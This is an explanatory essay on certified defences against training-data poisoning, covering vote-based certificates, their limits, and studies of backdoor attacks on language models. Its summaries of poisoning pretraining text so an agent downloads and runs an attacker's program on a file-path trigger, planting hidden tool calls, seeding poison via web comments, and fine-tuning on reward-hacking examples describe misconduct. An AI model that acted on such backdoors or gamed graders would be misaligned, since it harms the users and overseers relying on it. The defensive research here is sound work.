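Suppose a defender splits the training data for a two-class task into parts of 1,000 examples, and each base classifier is right about x 90% of the time. A million examples give 1,000 votes, typically 900 to 100, and a radius of about 400. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random sums, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most e^(−320). The formula then gives a limit of at least √(1,000,000 × 320), or about 17,900, well above 400. Doubling the data doubles both numbers. If ε instead falls more slowly than exponentially as the data grows, a vanishing share of the data is eventually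 enough for the attack, as Mahloujifar and colleagues point out.

### One input or many

All these limits apply to an attacker who can tailor the poison to one input. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, object that such limits can exaggerate the threat from an attacker who wants to raise the overall error rate. That attacker must use the same poisoned dataset against every input. In the two-circles example, which is extreme, flipping 0.1% of the labels can change the prediction for almost any chosen input, but each such attack changes only about 0.1% of all predictions. Collective certificates address this by covering many inputs that face the same attack.

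Suya and colleagues point to the gap between certificates and known attacks. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' improved partition voting with 500 parts has a certified accuracy of 0% when 250 images, or 0.5% of the data, are poisoned. The best attack Suya and colleagues knew of poisoned 3% of the data and only reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 81%. On MNIST, Finite Aggregation with 1,200 parts certifies nothing when 1% of the data is poisoned, while an attack that poisoned 3% reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%.

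This comparison is weaker than it looks. The certified accuracy is zero because 250 and 600 are half the number of parts, where the proof can't certify any prediction, whatever the data. The attacks also targeted different classifiers, and a better attack might do more damage, although Suya and colleagues doubt that one could reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero with 0.5% poison.

Their experiments with linear classifiers show a more basic problem with a formula based only on n. It can't reflect restrictions on what the attacker may insert. When they widened the range of pixel values allowed in poisoned images of ones and sevens from 0–1 to 0–10, the damage from 3% poison rose from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Such images would be invalid in practice, but the clean data was the same, so n can't have changed.

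Wang and colleagues defended limits for single inputs in their original paper. They argued that some inputs are harder to learn than others, and that individual limits are easy to summarize over a test set but hard to recover from an average. This is a good reason to study inputs separately, but it doesn't answer the objection about shared poison. Limits for single inputs are still the relevant ones when an attacker wants one particular loan application or email misclassified.

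## What the radius says about a real attacker

Chen and colleagues describe the certified radius as "the maximum attack intensity that the defense can defend". Just above the true radius, some attack succeeds, but many others of the same size may fail, and most published radii are only lower bounds on the true one. The description is easy to misread as a promise that the system is safe below the radius and fails above it.

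### Attacks larger than the radius

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* tested the 16-part ImageNet ensemble described earlier against attacks larger than its certificates cover. Its certified radii can't exceed 8. The attack put a black square in the middle of some training images and relabeled them as one class. The experimenters then added the same square to every validation image and counted how many the classifier put in that class.

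| Poisoned training images | 32 | 128 | 1,281 | 3,843 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of 16 × 16 pixels, single network | 70.3% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Square of 16 × 16 pixels, ensemble | 22.5% | 83.5% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Square of one pixel, single network | 0.1% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 80.9% |
| Square of one pixel, ensemble | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The one-pixel attack used 1,281 poisoned images, 160 times the largest radius the ensemble could have. It had almost no effect on the ensemble, given that about 0.1% of the validation images belong to the attacker's class anyway. Each network was trained on only about 80 of the poisoned images, apparently too few to learn such a faint signal, whereas the proof assumes that one poisoned image is enough to control a network.

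The larger square is easier to learn, and 128 images containing it were enough to defeat the same ensemble most of the time. How much poisoning an ensemble can withstand beyond its certified radius depends on the attack, so a defender who has seen it survive one attack can't rely on it to survive another.

### Attacks outside the poisoning model

A radius covers only the tampering that its poisoning model allows, and many systems learn from more than one dataset. Developers of a language model first pretrain it on a huge collection of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certify the fine-tuning stage. They split the fine-tuning data into parts, train a copy of the same pretrained model on each part, and let the copies vote.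 An attacker who had poisoned the pretraining text could influence every copy without touching the fine-tuning data, and even an unlimited radius would not protect against that.

Poison from pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of several models, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that linked a certain kind of file path to a command for downloading and running the attacker's program. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path, and almost never issued it for requests without one.

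### Certified mistakes and poisoned data

Even when an attack stays within the budget and the poisoning model, the guarantee is only that the classifier's label will stay the same, even if that label is wrong. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into 100 parts and certified each of 10,000 test images separately. Five insertions could not change 7,685 of the predictions, of which 5,396 were correct and 2,289 were wrong.

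No attacker caused those mistakes, because the training data was clean, as it usually is in experiments with certified defences. A company that collects data from strangers has only the data it received, which may already be poisoned. The guarantee can still be useful then, because the invariance condition applies both from clean data to poisoned data and from poisoned data to clean.

Let D be the data received and D* the clean data, which nobody has seen. Suppose the prediction on x has a certified radius of r, calculated from D, and the attacker made no more than r changes. If the distance between datasets is symmetric, undoing the attack takes as many changes as carrying it out, so D* is in P_r(D). The prediction is the same for every dataset in P_r(D), and therefore

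f_x(D*) = f_x(D).

Suppose the defender received the nine examples with six As and three Bs. The majority learner predicts A, with a radius of 1 for label flips. If the attacker flipped at most one label, the clean data had five, six or seven As, and the learner would have predicted A in each case. If the attacker flipped two, the clean data may have had four As and five Bs, in which case the learner would have predicted B without the attack.

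Both commonly used distances are symmetric. If the attacker can only insert data, the defender needs the deletion radius, as in the bagging example. With that correction, voting over separate parts of the data does not require clean training data, as Ghitu and Wicker point out.

The defender still doesn't know how much the attacker changed. The certificate guarantees only that either the clean data would have given the same label or the attacker made more than r changes, and the defender can't tell which from the votes.

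An attacker can even give a false label a large certified radius. Suppose 250 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the clean data, would have labeled an email spam by 150 votes to 100, for a radius of about 25. The attacker inserts one example into each of the 150 parts whose classifiers voted "spam", and all 150 switch. The defender now sees a unanimous vote for "legitimate" and calculates a radius of about 125, five times the radius the correct label had. The certificate is still sound, because the attacker made 150 changes, more than the 125 it covers.

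A large radius is therefore no evidence that the data is clean. The defender needs a limit on the tampering from some other source, such as records showing that only 100 of the training messages came from outside the company. If the attacker could only have inserted examples, and no more than those 100, a radius of 125 would guarantee that the insertions did not change the model's prediction.

Certified accuracy on a clean benchmark can't supply this limit. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, certified accuracy was 54% at a budget of five, but that figure covers hypothetical changes to the benchmark and doesn't measure how many changes anyone has made to a different dataset. The company could measure accuracy on its own data with a trustworthy test set, but an attacker who wanted a single email misclassified could succeed without changing the results on that test set.

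### Certifying that the answer is correct

Balcan and colleagues start from training data that may already be corrupt and certify that the predicted label is correct. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) calls this a correctness certificate, as opposed to a stability certificate. For each input x, a *robustly-reliable* learner returns a label and a level η. The label is correct as long as the attacker altered at most a fraction η of the training examples and the true rule belongs to a class of rules chosen in advance.

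With two labels, the learner takes each label in turn and finds the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the received data among those that give x that label. It returns the label whose rule fits better. The level η is the error rate of the worse fit minus 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the attacker stayed within η, the true rule has an error rate of at most η on the received data. Every rule that gives x the rejected label has a higher error rate, so the true rule must give x the returned label. An ordinary training algorithm can do the search if the learner adds m + 1 copies of x with the required label, because any rule that got x wrong would then make more than m errors.

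In the earlier example of nine points on a line, with Bs at 1 to 3, As at 4 to 9 and a cut-off as the true rule, any cut-off that gives B at 8.5 makes at least five errors. The level there is 5/9 − 1/9 = 4/9, so the limit is four altered examples, as before. At 4.5, a cut-off that gives B makes only one error, so the level is 0 and the guarantee holds only if no examples were altered. At 3.5, a cut-off that gives A and one that gives B can both fit the data perfectly, so the learner abstains.

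An attacker can lower the level as well as change the answer. If those nine examples are clean and the attacker relabels the As at 4 and 5, the answer at 8.5 is still A, but its level drops to 2/9. If the attacker instead replaces three of the As at 4 to 8 with Bs just above 8.5, the learner answers B, also with a level of 2/9. That answer is wrong, but the guarantee covered only two alterations and the attacker made three. A correctness certificate therefore depends on the unknown amount of poison, just as a stability certificate does.

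Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give this guarantee for more inputs than theirs does. Suppose two rules disagree on x and on only six training examples. If an attacker relabels three of the six, the dataset is three changes away from fitting either rule perfectly, so nobody could tell from the data which rule is true.

For flat boundaries and inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the share of inputs that get a confident answer is at least 1 − π√d(2η + ε), where η is the fraction of the data that is poisoned and ε is a small allowance for sampling error. With η = 1%, ε = 0.1% and nine dimensions, this bound is just over 80%. With the same η and ε, it reaches zero at about 230 dimensions, far fewer than the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

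The assumption about the true rule is a more serious obstacle. The only classes known to contain the true rule for recognizing cats are so broad that their low-error rules disagree about almost every new photograph. An extension of the method allows classes with no perfect rule, but its answers can then be wrong wherever every low-error rule in the class is wrong.

### One attack on many inputs

Certified accuracy assumes the attacker can choose a different poisoned dataset for each test input, although a real system trains on only one. A collective certificate instead gives the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned dataset can change.

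The 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues gives a formula for partition voting. Let a_g be 1 if the attacker changes part g and 0 otherwise. For test input x_j, let c be the original winner, n_c its votes and n_y the votes of a rival y. The attacker can change the prediction on x_j if some rival satisfies

n_c − (changed parts that voted for c) < n_y + (changed parts that didn't vote for y) + t/2,

where t is 1 if y wins ties against c and 0 otherwise. A solver picks the a_g to make as many predictions as possible satisfy this, subject to

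a_1 + a_2 + … + a_G ≤ insertions + deletions + 2 × modifications.

Subtracting the solver's maximum from the number of test inputs gives the number of predictions that must survive any attack within the budget. As in the vote-gap rule, the attacker controls every classifier whose part has changed.

Suppose five classifiers vote on three emails:

| Classifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
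| First email | A | A | A | B | B | A, 3–2 |
| Second email | B | B | A | A | A | A, 3–2 |
| Third email | A | A | B | A | B | A, 3–2 |

One changed vote can reverse any of these results, so all three radii are 0 and the individual certificates guarantee none of the predictions at a budget of one. But no classifier voted with the majority on all three emails, so at least one prediction survives whichever part the attacker changes, and the collective certificate is one out of three. At a budget of two, the attacker can change parts 3 and 4 and reverse all three results.

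The collective certificate doesn't identify which email survives. The second email survives if the attacker changes part 1, and the first survives if the attacker changes part 4. The recipient of the second email therefore gains no protection from an attacker who cares only about that email. Collective certificates are useful against attackers who want to do as much damage as possible across a system.

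On CIFAR-10 with 100 parts and a budget of five, the number of certified predictions rose from 7,685 to 8,137. The problem is NP-hard, and running the solver on the whole test set for a limited time gave only 7,744. The figure of 8,137 came from splitting the test images into small groups, solving each group separately and adding up the worst cases. This lets the attacker use a different dataset for each group, so the bound is still valid, and the solver makes much more progress on the smaller problems. At a budget of 25, the number of certified predictions rose from 2,593 to 2,987.

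These gains are modest compared with the gap Suya and colleagues pointed out between certificates and known attacks. Having to use the same poisoned dataset for every test image does restrict an attacker, but the proof still assumes that one bad example can control a classifier's answers to all 10,000 test images.

### Counts and fractions

The same radius can look large or small depending on whether it is expressed as a count or a share of the data. The table compares Levine and Feizi's median certificates for insertions with the backdoor attacks on language models by Souly and colleagues. The latter study, from October 2025, was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

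| Result | Examples | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, CIFAR-10 median | 9 | 0.018% |
| Certificate, MNIST median | about 500 | 0.83% |
| Attack on a model with 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% |
| Attack on a model with 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% |

The MNIST certificate covers about 5,000 times the share of the data that was poisoned in the attack on the largest model, but only twice the number of examples. Neither ratio shows that partition voting would have stopped the attack, since the data and models are completely different. But the count is a better guide to how much an attacker has to poison, since 250 documents were enough at every model size.

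Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model and tried to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

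The successful attacks show that the true radius is below 250 documents for the prompts they affect, but the failed attacks with 100 documents don't set a lower limit on it.

A defender using partition voting would need at least 501 parts and a unanimous vote to certify a prediction against 250 insertions. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would leave about 520 million for each of 501 parts. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. Larger datasets help the defender, who can make more parts of the same size while the number of insertions the attacker needs stays roughly the same.

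Later studies found that more complicated behavior needed many more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call, an instruction that makes a model run another program, while fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when those examples were almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and was not consistently related to their share of the data.

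Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to poison 0.1% of their pretraining text. They also tried smaller amounts with a trigger made of rare punctuation marks, which worked less well than the file paths. With the full amount, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, it did so on 1.4% of prompts, and on none when the trigger was missing. The 1.4% figure is unreliable because it comes from one training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%. At a fixed share of poison, the attack succeeded more often on larger models, which suggests that increasing model size alone won't protect against it.

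The fraction of corrupt text matters more to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compares models trained on clean text with models trained on text of which a share ε was corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was approximately C × ε^a, where C and a varied with model size and training length. By this formula, a fixed number of corrupt documents does less damage as the training set grows.

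In some cases, neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned examples predicts the effect. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as before the training. They then added clean examples with an ordinary instruction until 20% of the data was poisoned. Under the grading-script instruction, the rate rose to 16%, probably because the clean examples taught the model to associate the bad behavior with that instruction instead of with programming in general.

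The invariance condition accounts for such interactions because it concerns the whole training set, not just the poisoned examples. But a radius calculated before someone adds thousands of clean examples doesn't carry over to the larger dataset, because the additions also count as insertions and may far exceed the number the radius allows.

A radius also counts only the poisoned documents that reach the training set, and an attacker may have to plant many more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined attackers who post comments on web pages that later become training data, and estimated that 0.13% of their attempts would survive collection and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training set takes about 190,000 attempts, which an attacker could make with automated commenting. A defender needs an estimate like this to translate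 a radius into the effort an attack requires, and better filtering increases that effort without changing the radius.

### Certificates for generated text

Applying a radius to a language model requires deciding what counts as an unchanged output. Ghitu and Wicker use two definitions. An answer is *stable* if its first L tokens stay the same, and *valid* if the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text.

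The model copies in the ensemble write an answer by voting on one token at a time. Each copy sees the tokens chosen so far, so a change to the first token can alter every later vote. The vote-gap certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four are unchanged. To certify five tokens together, the defender calculates a radius for each and takes the smallest. An attack within that radius can't change the first token, so the copies vote on the second token from the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each token through the fifth.

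Stability is often stricter than a user needs. An answer that begins with "To clean the surface" instead of "You should clean the surface" may be just as safe. Validity concerns only the harmful alternative, which usually starts with few votes. Suppose 20 copies vote on the next token, with 11 for "You", 8 for "To" and 1 for "Mix", the first word of some dangerous advice. Two changed votes can put "To" ahead of "You", so the stability radius is 1. To put "Mix" strictly ahead of both, an attacker must change seven votes, taking some from each of the leaders, so the validity radius is 6.

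For a harmful sentence, the paper again takes the smallest of the radii for the individual tokens. This is safe but very cautious, because an attacker who wants the whole sentence has to obtain every token in turn, so the largest of the validity radii would also be a sound bound. A more important limit is that the defender has to specify the harmful text in advance, and the certificate for one sentence doesn't cover the same advice in other words.

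The largest radii came from a test of tool use. The training set had 50,000 requests, each paired with the tools an assistant should call, divided into 500 parts of 100. The harmful outputs were calls to any other available tool. The median reported radius was 249, close to the maximum of 250. Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the size of the smallest successful attack, so the median is 248 by the definition used for classifiers above. They describe this result as resistance to poisoning 0.5% of the data. That figure is right for insertions and deletions, but their distance counts a replacement as two changes, so the proof covers only 124 replacements, or about 0.25% of the data.

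The ensemble chose the correct tool in 67% of the tests, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The ensemble took 150 seconds to produce an answer on a single graphics processor because its 500 copies ran one after another, while the original model took 0.3 seconds. Adapting only the last three layers of each copy made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

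Radii for free-running text were much smaller. A second experiment used an ensemble of 20 copies and data recording which of two answers people preferred. For a model with 1 billion parameters, ordinary voting certified an average of 6.1 unchanged tokens against one change to the data, and half a token against nine. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised these averages to 8.1 and 0.8. Validity, which means that the attacker cannot bring about the specified harmful answer, lasted longer, for an average of 20.8 tokens against one change and 9.2 against nine. A collective certificate over batches of 100 prompts raised the average against nine changes to 22.9, but did not protect any particular prompt.

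The same ensembles did much better against an actual attack than their certified radii guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject. The attack worked best with Tesla as the subject, succeeding 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble of 20. A certificate from 20 votes covers at most about ten changes, so it guarantees nothing against an attack of that size.
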